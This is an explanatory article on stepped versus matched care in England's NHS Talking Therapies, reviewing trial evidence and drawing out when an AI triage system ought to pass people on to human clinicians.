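# When AI triage should pass people to human experts

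## Stepped care, matched care and AI triage

Stepped care and matched care are two ways for a psychological therapy service to decide how much treatment each person gets first. In stepped care, most people start with the least intensive treatment and move up if they do not improve. In matched care, which trials usually call stratified care, the service assigns people to low- or high-intensity treatment at their first assessment. Both exist because trained therapists are scarce. AI triage systems now make part of the same decision. Such a system questions a person first and decides, or recommends, what level of care they get and how soon, so its designers must decide when it should pass someone to a human expert. Passing someone to an expert is an escalation, whether it happens at first contact or weeks later.

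A 41-year-old man with depression, for example, might have slept badly since the spring and begun to make mistakes at work. In England he can refer himself without a diagnosis to NHS Talking Therapies, the health service's free programme for anxiety and depression (NHS, *Talking therapies*, 2025). A clinician assesses him and gives him two questionnaires. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about depression and is scored from 0 to 27, and the GAD-7 has seven about anxiety and is scored from 0 to 21. The threshold for a likely case is 10 on the PHQ-9 and 8 on the GAD-7 (NHS England, *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual*, 2018, updated March 2024). He scores 15 on the PHQ-9 and 9 on the GAD-7, both above the threshold.

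Under stepped care he starts with guided self-help, which combines lessons on managing low mood with short contacts with a practitioner who helps him use them. The number of contacts varies between services. In their trial protocol, *Developing stepped care treatment for depression (STEPS)*, Hill, Kuyken and Richards (2014) planned five weekly contacts of 30 minutes, mostly by phone, and a review at a sixth. Treatment ends if the patient scores 9 or less on the PHQ-9 at the review. At 13 or more, the therapist offers cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on the habits of thought and behaviour that keep a depression going. At 10 to 12, the patient and therapist discuss what to do next. The man's score has fallen from 15 to 14, so he steps up to between 8 and 20 sessions of 50 minutes with a fully trained therapist.

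Under matched care, he might skip the self-help lessons. The assessor learns that this is his third episode and that an earlier self-help course did not help him, judges that brief treatment will fail again, and books him straight into CBT. This spares him six weeks of ineffective treatment if the assessor is right, but if brief treatment would have worked, he uses therapist hours he did not need and someone else waits longer.

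Matched care depends on that judgement. Hill and colleagues argued in 2014 that no known indicator, including severity, predicted response to treatment well enough to match people to care. They cited a pooled analysis of 2,470 patients in which people with severe symptoms gained at least as much from low-intensity treatment as people who were less ill. This is evidence against sorting people by severity alone, but the analysis did not compare self-help with CBT, so it doesn't show which of them a severely depressed person should have. Trials have since compared stepped and matched care directly.

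### Low- and high-intensity treatment in England

NHS Talking Therapies, which began in 2008, is a stepped service that matches some patients to a level of treatment at the start. At the low-intensity level, psychological wellbeing practitioners deliver brief, inexpensive treatments such as guided self-help, group classes and online courses. High-intensity therapists train in a particular therapy, such as CBT or interpersonal psychotherapy, and give longer courses of it. Patients at both levels fill in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 at every session. People with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or social anxiety disorder go straight to a high-intensity therapist, because the evidence for low-intensity treatment of those conditions is weak. For more severe depression, the service's manual gives triage designers two different rules. In the text, these patients go straight to high-intensity treatment,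 but the table of recommended therapies also lists guided self-help and problem solving for them.

National totals show the pressure on therapists' time. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2024-25* records 1.81 million referrals in the year and 670,419 completed courses of treatment, with an average of 8.4 sessions and a recovery rate of 50.5%. Those courses reach only around 13% of people in the community with anxiety or depression, according to the *Committee discussion* in the guidance on referral chatbots from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for Anxiety and Depression National workforce census* counted the equivalent of 6,913 full-time high-intensity staff and 4,695 low-intensity staff in March 2024, trainees included,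 or about 156 referrals a year per full-time equivalent. The low-intensity tier is also harder to keep staffed, with 21% of its workers leaving their posts during the census year, compared with 10% of high-intensity therapists.

Self-help with six 30-minute contacts takes three hours of a practitioner's time, and twelve sessions of CBT take ten hours of a therapist's. If everyone starts with self-help and a share p steps up to CBT, the average person uses 3 + 10p hours of staff time, against 10 hours if everyone goes straight to CBT. Stepped care therefore uses fewer hours as long as p is below 0.7. This rough calculation leaves out supervision, the difference in pay between practitioners and therapists and, more seriously, the harm to people who spend six weeks on a treatment that does not help them.

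Matching patients to treatments also uses expert time, during assessment. In *Delivering stepped care*, Richards, Bower and colleagues followed 7,698 people referred to four English services that were trying to implement national stepped care guidelines. The share of patients who went directly to high-intensity treatment ranged from 3% to 45% across the services. At one site, senior clinicians did the sorting themselves and had so little time left that only 40 of the 1,185 people assessed got high-intensity treatment. Most of the others treated there worked through an online course on their own. Much of the appeal of AI triage is that software can question patients, leaving clinicians more time for treatment.

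### How stepped care corrects its own mistakes

Stepped care starts most people on a low-intensity treatment and relies on finding those who need more later, so the first decision does not have to be accurate. Richards and colleagues describe such a system as self-correcting, because people who do not benefit from the first treatment move up to a stronger one. This is true only if someone keeps measuring progress and the people who do not improve actually move up before they leave care.

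The English programme measures outcomes well. Before it began, most therapy services tried to collect scores only at the start and end of treatment, and lost the end score whenever someone stopped early. Patients without an end score tended to have done worse, so services overestimated their results. The programme collects scores at every session, which gives it outcome data on 98.5% of the people who have a course of treatment. Scores can still miss a problem. People with social anxiety disorder often avoid the situations they fear, and a sizeable proportion of them score below the GAD-7 cut-off even though the condition is disabling them.

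Services have fallen short in moving people up. Under the manual, they should schedule reviews and provide at least one full course of high-intensity treatment to anyone who is still a case after the low-intensity tier. In the four services that Richards and colleagues studied, the step-up rate, the share of people who start at the low-intensity tier and later move to high-intensity treatment, was below 10%. Hill and colleagues noted that it ranged from 0 to 50% across all services in the national programme's first year. About half of the people who finish treatment recover, so recovery alone can hardly explain a step-up rate under 10%, though the two figures come from different years and services.

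Stepping up can also involve a long wait. City & Hackney Talking Therapies (2025), a London service, reported that its longest current waits in October of that year were 5 weeks to start low-intensity treatment and 25 weeks to step up from it, with 212 people in the step-up queue. At those waits, the man with a PHQ-9 score of 15 would spend 5 weeks waiting for self-help, 6 weeks in it and 25 more in the next queue, a total of 36 weeks before his first session of CBT. He could still face a long wait under matched care, since people sent on directly from assessment waited up to 21 weeks. These are the longest waits at one service, but national figures would not reveal them. NHS Digital reports that 85.2% of people who finished treatment in June 2026 had waited less than six weeks, but this counts only the wait for the first session. People who give up in the second queue stop filling in questionnaires,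 so a stepping rule has no new scores to act on.

### Three places for an AI triage system

How much of this carries over to AI depends on where the software sits and who is there to take over from it.

Referral assistants handle a person's first contact with a clinical service. Limbic Access, a chatbot used by about 40% of NHS Talking Therapies services, collects a person's details, symptoms and questionnaire scores and gives the clinician a report that includes a summary of risk. Wysa's Digital Referral Assistant does similar work and flags people for review using criteria that each service chooses. According to NICE's *Information about the technologies*, a licence for either costs under £7 per referral. If there is concern about risk, a health professional from the service contacts the patient. Neither tool turns anyone away by itself, and the manual requires a clinician to carry out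 a full assessment before anyone records a person's main problem. Everyone who is eligible should therefore reach a human, and the software mostly affects how soon that happens and what the clinician reads beforehand.

Experts who advised NICE worried that the algorithms could present information selectively and steer a clinician towards the wrong diagnosis. The committee still judged the tools low-risk to use while more evidence is gathered. Most of its evidence came from the companies or from papers whose authors mostly had ties to them, and hardly any of it compared services with and without the tools. NICE's *Recommendations* therefore allow two products for three years while the companies collect better data. In general medicine, the NHS App will use AI to direct patients to family doctors, pharmacies or emergency departments. The tool should reach 200,000 people in its first year, according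 to *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026). It has more room for error than the tools NICE assessed, because someone it wrongly sends to a pharmacy has no clinical assessment already booked to catch the mistake.

People also consult general chatbots on their own, outside any service. In the UK, 37% of adults have used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, according to research cited in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), an announcement from the MHRA, the country's medical device regulator. Some of these chatbots may fall under medical device rules and others may not. In a British Psychological Society poll of 197 practitioners, 88% were worried about the lack of clinical oversight, as Newton (2026) reported in *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*. The poll measures worry among a small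 group of professionals, not how often harm occurs, but general chatbots do lack a clinician to oversee them. A chatbot can urge the user to see a doctor or give them a number to ring, but the user has to do the rest. Ringing may not help much either. The mental health option on NHS 111, the health service's phone line, received over 162,000 calls in January 2025 and staff answered 64.9% of them, according to NHS Providers (2025), which represents NHS trusts.

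The third place is the low-intensity tier itself, where an AI programme delivers the treatment. This tier has long included online courses, and NHS Talking Therapies recorded 500,034 sessions of internet-enabled therapy in 2024–25. Generative AI makes the programme conversational. The best-known example is Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College in the United States. Its developers include the psychiatrist Michael Heinz, whose work is profiled in *Michael Heinz outlines vision for AI mental health care* (Hughes, 2026). *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial by Heinz and colleagues in which users' symptoms fell more than those of people on a waiting list. This is a weak test for a service that already offers guided self-help with a practitioner, because it does not show which of the two works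 better.

Who receives an escalated person depends on the contract. In a stepped service, the person joins the queue for a high-intensity therapist. An AI programme that someone downloads alone may have nobody to hand over to, which leaves the user in the same position as someone using a general chatbot. In both cases, the same software may now treat the person, measure their progress and flag when treatment fails, so a single fault can disrupt all three. The Centre for Mental Health's November 2026 briefing, *Digital and AI tools in mental health care*, finds established evidence for tools that support human contact without replacing it, where a support worker or clinician has already identified the need. An AI programme that people use first, with no human assessment, does not fit that description.

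### Counting the errors

Any system that sorts people makes two kinds of error, and a table of invented counts shows both. Suppose 1,000 people contact a service, and a full clinical assessment would find that 100 of them need a human expert.

| | Need a human expert | Do not need one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System escalates | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| System keeps at the low-intensity tier | 20 | 720 | 740 |
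| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people in need whom the system escalates, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people not in need whom it does not escalate, here 720 of 900, also 80%. The 20 people in the middle row who needed an expert are missed severe cases. Clinicians call this error under-triage, which means giving a case less urgency than it needs. The opposite error, over-triage, affected 180 people here. If a system has several levels of urgency, it can also under-triage someone it escalates, for instance by giving a person an appointment in two weeks when they needed one tonight.

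The workload can change a lot even if both percentages stay the same. If only 10 in 1,000 people need an expert, which may be closer to the rate among users of a general chatbot, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity escalates 8 people who need one and 198 who do not. Its designers can reduce the 198 by raising the escalation threshold, the level of estimated risk or need above which the system sends a person to a human, but the system will then miss more people who need an expert. The right balance depends on the consequences of each error.

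How well matched care works depends on this table. Pure stepped care hardly uses it at first contact, since it escalates almost nobody then, and its errors show up later. Judging either system, or an AI version of it, therefore means looking at missed severe cases, the step-up rate and dropout together. Dropout means leaving treatment before its planned end without agreeing this with the service. If the man with depression stops logging in during week three, he counts as a dropout and lowers the step-up rate. If he needed an expert all along, he is also a missed severe case, which nobody will record unless someone rings him.

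## What trials comparing stepped and matched care found

*Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial closest to the choice an English service faces. It took place in four NHS Talking Therapies services in northern England that already used stepped care. The researchers changed only how people reached the treatments, not the treatments themselves.

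### How the main trial sorted people

The researchers randomised clinicians instead of patients, because a clinician who used an algorithm for one patient might find it hard to ignore for the next. Thirty psychological wellbeing practitioners took part, split equally between matched and stepped care. Both groups spoke to each patient by phone for about 40 minutes, following the same interview schedule, and typed the answers into the same application. In the matched group, the application then recommended low- or high-intensity treatment. In the stepped group, it only stored the data, and practitioners followed national guidance, sometimes after consulting a supervisor.

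The recommendation combined a forecast with fixed rules. A machine learning model estimated each person's chance of full remission after treatment from their depression score, their anxiety score, how far the symptoms interfered with work and daily life, their personality traits, whether they had a job, and their race and ethnicity. People with a better outlook were classed as "standard" cases and got a low-intensity recommendation, while the rest were classed as "complex" and got a high-intensity one. Under the fixed rules, anyone with certain disorders, such as PTSD or social anxiety disorder, got a high-intensity recommendation whatever the forecast. The practitioner then discussed the recommendation with the patient before recording a final decision.

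The man from the earlier example would have been close to the average patient in this trial, whose PHQ-9 score was 15.5. But the model doesn't use his previous episodes or the failed self-help course that was decisive for his assessor. A practising clinician who reviewed the trial for the Mental Elf, a website that appraises mental health research, similarly suggested in *Stratified care versus stepped care for depression* that previous therapy and physical health be added to the algorithm.

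The trial covered only people the services had accepted for treatment. Services of this kind do not take people who are at acute risk of suicide, who have psychosis, bipolar disorder, severe learning disabilities or substance dependence, or whose problem is not a common mental disorder. According to the paper's flow diagram, Delgadillo and colleagues screened 1,453 people and excluded 177 (about one in eight) as ineligible for the service and 325 who never attended treatment. That left 951 patients, 583 in the matched group and 368 in the stepped group.

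### Remission, treatment and cost

Remission here means a final PHQ-9 score that is below 10 and at least 6 points lower than at the start. The main comparison therefore left out 149 people who already scored below 10.

| | Matched care | Stepped care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 583 | 368 |
| Went straight to high-intensity treatment | 286 (49.1%) | 79 (21.5%) |
| Started at the low-intensity tier | 297 (50.9%) | 289 (78.5%) |
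| Stepped up, as a share of low-intensity starters | 46 (15.5%) | 28 (9.7%) |
| Had high-intensity treatment at any point | 332 (56.9%) | 107 (29.1%) |
| Remission, all cases | 264 of 505 (52.3%) | 134 of 297 (45.1%) |
| Remission, standard cases | 201 of 345 (58.3%) | 112 of 232 (48.3%) |
| Remission, complex cases | 63 of 160 (39.4%) | 22 of 65 (33.8%) |
| Dropout | 166 of 542 (30.6%) | 107 of 348 (30.7%) |

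Matched care raised remission by about 7 percentage points, or one extra remission for every 14 people. The odds ratio was 1.40 (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.87), so the true benefit could be anywhere from about 1 to 15 percentage points. Remission from anxiety, measured with the GAD-7, was also slightly more common under matched care (49.4% against 46.2%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

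Matched care cost about £105 more per patient because more people had long courses of therapy. That works out at roughly £1,500 for each extra remission. In the trial's own analysis, matched care had a 50% chance of being good value if a commissioner would pay £1,320 for an extra remission, and a 90% chance if they would pay £3,050. The analysis counted only the cost of treatment, so it leaves out any later savings, such as those from fewer GP visits.

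Dropout was almost identical in the two groups, even though matched care sent far more people to treatments with longer waiting lists. The dropout figures for both groups exclude people who never started, however. Of the 1,276 people the services considered suitable, 325 never attended and another 273 are known to have dropped out, so nearly half (598) were lost before the first session or before the planned end of treatment.

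### Few people stepped up

Among people who started at the low-intensity tier, 9.7% in the stepped group (28 people) and 15.5% in the matched group (46 people) went on to high-intensity treatment. The paper reports 7.6% and 13.9% for the same counts, but neither is a step-up rate, and the two can't be compared because their denominators differ. The 7.6% for stepped care is a share of the whole group of 368, while the 13.9% for matched care is a share of the 332 people who had high-intensity treatment.

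Recovery does not explain why so few people stepped up. In the stepped group, 163 of the 297 people in the main comparison ended without remission, and only 107 people in the whole group had high-intensity treatment. Even if none of those 107 reached remission, at least 56 others finished low-intensity treatment without remission and never moved up. A more realistic estimate is about 115, four times the number who stepped up, assuming that people who had only low-intensity treatment did as well as the group average.

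Some of those people may not have needed more treatment. Someone whose score falls from 12 to 8 is below the threshold for a likely case, but the trial does not count them as in remission because they improved by less than 6 points. Others will have dropped out, declined a second treatment or never been offered one, and the published counts do not separate these groups. Whatever the reason, a service is not correcting its first decision if most people who have not recovered leave without a second treatment. The services that Richards and colleagues studied had the same problem.

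The trial compared matched care with stepped care as English services deliver it, with a weak second step. A service that reliably moved people up might have narrowed or closed the gap.

### Why the complex cases gained less

Delgadillo and colleagues found that matched care produced a statistically significant gain in remission only in standard cases, from 48.3% with stepped care to 58.3%. In complex cases remission rose from 33.8% to 39.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. They had expected matched care to work by getting complex cases to a therapist sooner.

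The trial was too small to show whether standard and complex cases responded differently to matched care, so it doesn't support the conclusion that only standard cases benefit. The stepped group included only 65 complex cases. The odds ratio for complex cases was 1.28, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 2.35, which includes the 1.50 found in standard cases.

There is also reason to expect disappointing results from this kind of matching, because the model forecasts who will do badly, not who will do better with a therapist than with guided self-help. A person with long-standing depression, no job and marked personality difficulties may have a poor outlook with either treatment. Delgadillo and colleagues themselves suggest that some complex cases had chronic conditions that nothing in these services would improve. To use scarce therapist hours well, a triage system would need to estimate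 how much a person's chances differ between the two treatments. That is harder, because each person in the training data received only one course of care and nobody observed how they would have done on the other.

Standard cases gained partly because many of them went straight to high-intensity treatment, although the algorithm was supposed to keep them at the low-intensity tier. In the matched group, 286 people went straight to high-intensity treatment, but only 160 people in the group were complex cases. At least 126 of the 286 were therefore standard cases, which is 30% of the group's standard cases. Practitioners departed from the algorithm's recommendation in only 60 cases. Even if all 60 were standard cases moved up to high-intensity treatment, the algorithm must have recommended that treatment for at least 66 other standard cases. Only its fixed rules about diagnosis could have produced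 that recommendation for a standard case.

The stepped group was supposed to follow the same guidance on diagnosis, but no software enforced it. At most 79 of its 303 standard cases (26%) went straight to the higher step of care, and fewer did if any of the 79 were complex. Some of the algorithm's benefit may therefore have come from applying an existing rule more consistently, which a checklist could do without any forecast. But if the benefit came from sending people with anxiety disorders to the right therapist, their anxiety scores should have improved more clearly than they did.

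### Better matching or more therapy?

Twice as many people in the matched group as in the stepped group had high-intensity treatment, so the gain may have come entirely from the extra therapy rather than from the algorithm's choice of whom to send. Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that English services which give more people high-intensity treatment tend to get better results.

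For every 100 patients, matched care gave about 28 more people high-intensity treatment and produced about 7 more remissions. If the extra therapy alone accounted for those remissions, each additional course raised a person's chance of remission by about 25 percentage points more than low-intensity treatment would have. That would be a large advantage for one active treatment over another, so it is reasonable to suspect that something else contributed, either good matching or a difference between the groups. But the 7-point difference is so uncertain that the gain per course could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 50 points. The trial therefore can't show whether the extra therapy alone explains the result.

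A third group could have shown whether the matching itself increased remissions. Its practitioners would have filled the same number of high-intensity places as the matched group had, either by their own judgement or by lottery. Without such a group, the trial supports giving more people high-intensity treatment at least as strongly as it supports the algorithm.

Other features of the trial make the size of the gain uncertain. Patients in the matched group were more ill at the start, with an average PHQ-9 score of 16.1 against 14.5. More of them were complex cases (27.4% against 17.7%) and more were unemployed (22.5% against 15.2%). The main analysis adjusted only for the starting PHQ-9 score. Having more complex cases should have worsened the matched group's results, so the imbalance may hide some of the benefit. Practitioners also knew their group before they recruited anyone, and the matched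 group recruited 583 people against 368 in the stepped group. The researchers attribute the difference to quicker assessments, since practitioners with a recommendation had less need to consult colleagues. That is plausible, but the imbalance suggests the two groups may also have recruited different kinds of people.

The timing of the final score probably favoured matched care. The researchers measured each person's outcome at their last session. High-intensity courses last longer, so on average the matched group's final scores came later, and depression often eases with time under any treatment. Measuring everyone a fixed time after assessment, such as a year, would have removed this advantage and shown whether the gain lasted.

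The sample was also 95% White. The algorithm uses ethnicity to make its forecasts, but only 45 patients came from other groups, far too few to show whether those forecasts are accurate for them.

Longer waits were the downside this design was least able to detect. Patients from both groups used the same services and saw the first available clinician, so any delay caused by the extra demand for therapists affected both groups. If a whole service adopted the algorithm, it would need almost twice as many high-intensity places or its waiting list would grow.

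### A service that moved from matched to stepped care

A large service in the north-east of England began with a form of matched care, in which assessors sent people they considered severe or complex straight to the high-intensity waiting list. By the end of the first year, waits for high-intensity therapy were unacceptably long, while low-intensity staff had time to spare. During the second year, the service decided to start most people at the low-intensity tier, including some with PTSD or social anxiety, because it judged early support better than a long wait for the recommended therapy.

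*Impact of a progressive stepped care approach* (Boyd, Baker and Reilly, 2019) compared patients treated in year two, under matched care, with patients treated in year four, under stepped care. Recovery, defined as starting above the threshold on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 and ending below it on both, rose from 40% to 49%. After adjustment for age, employment, starting scores and other factors, the odds of recovery were 1.53 times higher under stepped care. People with severe depression scores also did better in year four, with an odds ratio of 1.61. This appears to be the opposite of the trial's result.

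It is much weaker evidence, because nothing was randomised and a service can change a lot in two years. Boyd and colleagues suggest that more standardised low-intensity treatment may explain part of the improvement. They argue that staff shortages, which cut capacity by about 15% a year, would have offset any natural improvement, but they did not measure this. The data come from one service and include only people who attended at least two sessions. The diagnosis records were too unreliable to use, and the analysis did not account for waiting times.

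The statistical model is also flawed because it adjusts for the reason each person was discharged, such as completing treatment or dropping out. Those reasons partly result from how the service was organised, so adjusting for them can remove or exaggerate a real effect. This probably mattered little here, since the unadjusted figures of 40% and 49% already give an odds ratio of about 1.44.

In year two, 12.3% of patients started at the low-intensity tier and stepped up, and another 58.7% had low-intensity treatment only, so about 17% of those who started at low intensity stepped up. In year four the figures were 23.4% and 64.2%, a step-up rate of about 27%. The year-four rate is nearly three times the rate in the trial's stepped group, though leaving out people with only one session inflates it somewhat. The share of patients who had high-intensity treatment at any point fell only from 41%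 to 36%.

Under stepped care, the north-eastern service gave high-intensity treatment to 36% of its patients, compared with 29% in the trial's stepped group. It gave that treatment later, to people who had already tried something lighter. This helps reconcile the two studies. Stepped care did well where many people moved up and badly where few did, and matched care did badly where the therapists' queue was full. Two studies with different designs can't prove that pattern, but it is consistent with how each model is meant to work.

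An older Dutch trial, *Stepped care vs. matched care for mood and anxiety disorders* (Van Straten, Tiemens and colleagues, 2006), randomised 702 patients in 12 mental health settings to traditional matched care or to stepped care that began with brief therapy or CBT. Patients in the stepped groups recovered somewhat more often, with odds ratios between 1.26 and 1.48, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that stepped care was at least as effective. However, only 69% of patients responded to the follow-up interviews, and the first step was therapy, which is more intensive than guided self-help and much more intensive than an app. The trial therefore gives little support for starting people on something much lighter.

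### Link-me: software that sorts people in the waiting room

In the English trial a clinician questioned the patient and typed in the answers, while in Australia patients in 23 general practices entered their own answers on a tablet in the waiting room. The Australian tool, Link-me, asks 23 questions about current symptoms, mental health history, general health, living situation, money and gender, according to Healio's *Prognosis-matched care may reduce psychological distress related to anxiety, depression* (2021). It uses the answers to predict how severe the person's anxiety or depression will be in three months, then places them in a minimal/mild, moderate or severe group.

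Fletcher, Spittal and colleagues, in *Clinical efficacy of a Decision Support Tool (Link-me)*, invited 24,616 patients to complete the eligibility survey and randomised 1,671 of them to matched care or usual care. They excluded people with a moderate forecast because suitable services for them already existed. In matched care, people with a mild forecast saw low-intensity options on the tablet, such as websites, apps and phone services, and received the links by email. People with a severe forecast could have up to eight contacts with a care navigator, a trained worker who helped them write a care plan and find services, and some received money towards the cost. People in usual care got advice to raise any concerns with their GP.

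After six months, distress had fallen 0.09 standard deviations further under matched care, a very small difference. All of it came from the severe group, where the difference was 0.26, and the mild group did not benefit. Chatterton, Harris and colleagues (2022) report in *Economic evaluation of a Decision Support Tool* that the differences in the same patients were no longer statistically significant after a year. Matched care cost more and produced no measurable gain in quality-adjusted life years, the unit health systems use to compare treatments. More than half of the participants had missing data on costs and quality of life, which the researchers filled in with statistical estimates.

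It is hard to say how much the sorting contributed even to the early gain, because patients in the severe group got a forecast and a care navigator together. Care navigation resembles collaborative care, which already has good evidence behind it. A reviewer for the Mental Elf noted in *Could a decision support tool help to guide mental health treatment* that no group received the new services without the tool. The trial also compared matched care with usual care, so it can't show whether matched care beats stepped care. It does show that software can sort people from their own answers and send the less ill ones to low-intensity help without a clinician, at about seven Australian dollars for each person invited. But the people it sent there were no better off than those told to talk to their GP.

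### Why trials against usual care can't settle the choice

Most trials of stepped care compare it with usual care, and the pooled results are good. *Effectiveness of stepped care for mental health disorders* (Jeitani, Fahey and colleagues, 2024) combined ten systematic reviews covering 38 studies. People with depression were 1.57 times as likely to be in remission after four to six months of stepped care as people in the comparison groups, though results varied widely between trials.

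Those figures depend on what usual care was. *Stepped care treatment delivery for depression*, by van Straten, Hill and colleagues, pooled ten trials with 4,580 patients. Stepped care reduced depression by 0.34 standard deviations more than usual care at six months. But the trial researchers found these patients through screening, and in several trials they did not tell the GP that a patient in the usual-care group was depressed. The reviewers concluded that usual care "probably more closely resembled 'no care'". The trials also had no matched care group, so they do not show whether matched care would have reduced depression more or less than stepped care did.

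The label "stepped care" also covers very different approaches. Only two of the ten trials started people on a light treatment and moved them to something stronger. Most of the other eight tested an American model in which a team offers problem-solving therapy, antidepressants or both, then reviews progress and adjusts. The pooled effect was 0.07 for the two trials and 0.41 for the other eight. Van Straten, Hill and colleagues warn against treating this difference as evidence against the kind of stepped care that England uses, because two trials are very few and the contrast depends heavily on one study in Chile with an unusually large effect.

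Ho, Yeung and colleagues (2016), in *The Efficacy and Cost-Effectiveness of Stepped Care Prevention and Treatment*, looked only at stepped care that began with self-help, the closest match to starting with an online or AI programme. They found four treatment trials with 488 participants. Stepped care did better than usual care for anxiety, but not significantly better for depression. Firth, Barkham and Kellett (2015), in *The clinical effectiveness of stepped care systems for depression*, judged stepped care at least as effective as usual care but not yet proven superior. Kampman, van Balkom and colleagues (2020), in *Stepped-care versus treatment as usual in panic disorder*, used a stronger comparison, guideline-based treatment.

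Commissioners can conclude from these studies that organised, monitored care is better than leaving depressed people to find help on their own, but the studies give almost no guidance on whom to send straight to a therapist.

### What carries over to AI triage

In the main trial, a trained practitioner spoke to every patient in both the stepped and matched groups for about 40 minutes before anyone chose a treatment. The algorithm was used only after that conversation, and only for people the services had already accepted. An AI triage system that is the first contact would also have to handle the one in eight whom the services excluded, including anyone in acute danger. The trial provides no evidence about how well software would identify them. The clinician who reviewed the trial for the Mental Elf thought services should use such an algorithm only after a full individual assessment that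 includes risk.

The fixed rules also depended on the interview. Software can easily collect questionnaire scores and employment status, but it can apply a rule about PTSD only if the person's PTSD has been identified. Boyd and colleagues note that people with PTSD may first present with depression or anxiety and disclose the trauma several sessions into treatment. A practitioner can also miss PTSD at first assessment, but has 40 minutes of conversation in which signs of it may emerge. A chatbot that relies on two questionnaires would put many of these people in the low-intensity tier, and the rule that probably moved many of the trial's standard cases would never apply to them.

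Practitioners and patients also made the final decision together. They followed the algorithm in 90% of cases and departed from it in the other 60 cases. The trial did not compare outcomes between people who followed the recommendation and people who did not, so nobody knows whether the departures helped. A system that decides by itself loses whatever the discussions between practitioners and patients added. Practitioners who had never seen the recommendation made the same choice as the algorithm in only 63% of cases, so many of those in the matched group were probably deferring to the software, and their high agreement does not prove that the recommendations were right.

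Designers should also expect many escalations. In the matched group, 49% of patients went straight to high-intensity treatment, compared with 21% in the stepped group. Among 1,000 similar people, using the same algorithm would produce about 490 immediate referrals to a therapist instead of about 215. A service that adopts AI triage to reduce its therapists' workload may therefore increase it.

Human practitioners delivered the trial's low-intensity tier too, in up to eight 30-minute sessions held individually, in groups or by phone alongside an online course. The algorithm forecasts a person's chance of remission in a service that works like that. If an AI programme replaces the practitioner, the same scores may correspond to a different chance of recovery, and the line between standard and complex cases may be in the wrong place. Anyone reusing the algorithm in that setting would first have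 to re-estimate those chances with data from people who started the AI programme, including those who stopped using it.

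## Deciding who needs a human at first contact

An AI triage system should send someone to a human straight away if they may be in danger now, may have a condition that low-intensity treatment does not suit, seem unlikely to recover with such treatment, or ask for a human. Someone who has just taken an overdose needs an ambulance, while someone with PTSD needs a trained therapist in the next few weeks. A system that combines both needs into one urgency score will serve at least one of these people badly.

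### Four reasons to escalate at once

The signals of present danger are a recent overdose or injury, a clear plan or intention to end one's life, an inability to stay safe, or a threat to someone else. Thoughts of suicide alone are not enough. They are often part of depression and anxiety, and NHS England's manual tells services not to turn people away automatically because of them or because of a past attempt. Someone with clear plans or current intent needs more than Talking Therapies can offer, so the service should follow its risk protocol and bring in specialists. Triage software can apply this distinction as a fixed rule. A plan or intent should bring a crisis clinician into the conversation within minutes, and thoughts without a plan should lead to a call from one of the service's own clinicians the same day. Giving the person a helpline number is a much weaker response because the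 call may go unanswered.

Some conditions need a therapist or a different service, whatever the person's scores. People with PTSD or social anxiety disorder should see a high-intensity therapist in the same service, and can usually wait the ordinary time. People whose main problem is psychosis, bipolar disorder or an eating disorder need a team, and a senior clinician should speak to them within a day or two to arrange it. A fixed rule should trigger these referrals too, but it needs direct questions about each condition, because the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 do not cover flashbacks, hearing voices or spells of unusually high mood.

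The rule should bring in a clinician and leave the referral open. According to NHS England, people already under specialist mental health care can still have treatment if depression or anxiety is their main problem. So can people who use drugs or alcohol, as long as they can attend and take part. A history of childhood abuse or forced migration does not exclude anyone either. Software that ended a referral when someone mentioned bipolar disorder would break this guidance.

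A poor expected outcome is the least urgent reason to pass someone to a human, and the only one that naturally calls for a score. No single answer shows that someone is likely to do badly at the low-intensity tier, so a model has to weigh several, as the main trial's algorithm did. Such a model predicts who will do badly, not who would do better with a therapist, so it should only make a recommendation to an assessor, who decides with the person at the normal assessment. A fixed rule works better for people who have already completed guided self-help without recovering. The manual says they should step up to more intensive treatment, and a new referral is no reason to make them repeat the self-help.

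The last reason to pass someone to a human is that they ask for one. They need no qualifying score, and a practitioner can ring back by the next working day. A service can offer a conversation to everyone who asks without promising them all a course of high-intensity therapy, such as twelve sessions of CBT.

In *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who had mental health conditions and had used general chatbots for support. The participants found the chatbots useful for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, but not for trauma, suicidal thoughts or complicated social problems. Many based that judgement on previous therapy. This suggests that a request for a human can provide information that a questionnaire misses. But interviews with 20 people who have experience of therapy can't show that someone in their first crisis would recognise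 the need for a human and ask for one, so a system should never treat the absence of a request as a sign that the person is fine.

Other people prefer software to a human. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a scenario given to its advisers, in which a patient with depression keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try software. That patient can reasonably choose software as a treatment, but the rule about danger should still apply. At the same meeting, Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research charity, raised the problem that people who avoid therapy are also likely to ignore a chatbot's warnings, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

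### Why one severity score cannot do all four jobs

A 22-year-old student might score 12 on the PHQ-9, which is above the threshold for a likely case of depression but well below the 2022–23 average of 17.2 for people treated for depression in the English programme. He might also hear voices commenting on what he does and have started to believe that his flatmates are recording him. The PHQ-9 has no question about either. A rule based only on his score would offer him an online course, but he needs specialist assessment within days.

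A 52-year-old woman scores 21. She lost her job two months ago, has never been depressed, has no thoughts of harming herself, and wants to start something this week. The model predicts that she has a good chance of recovering with guided self-help. The severity rule would put her in the queue for a therapist, where she could wait months and delay someone else.

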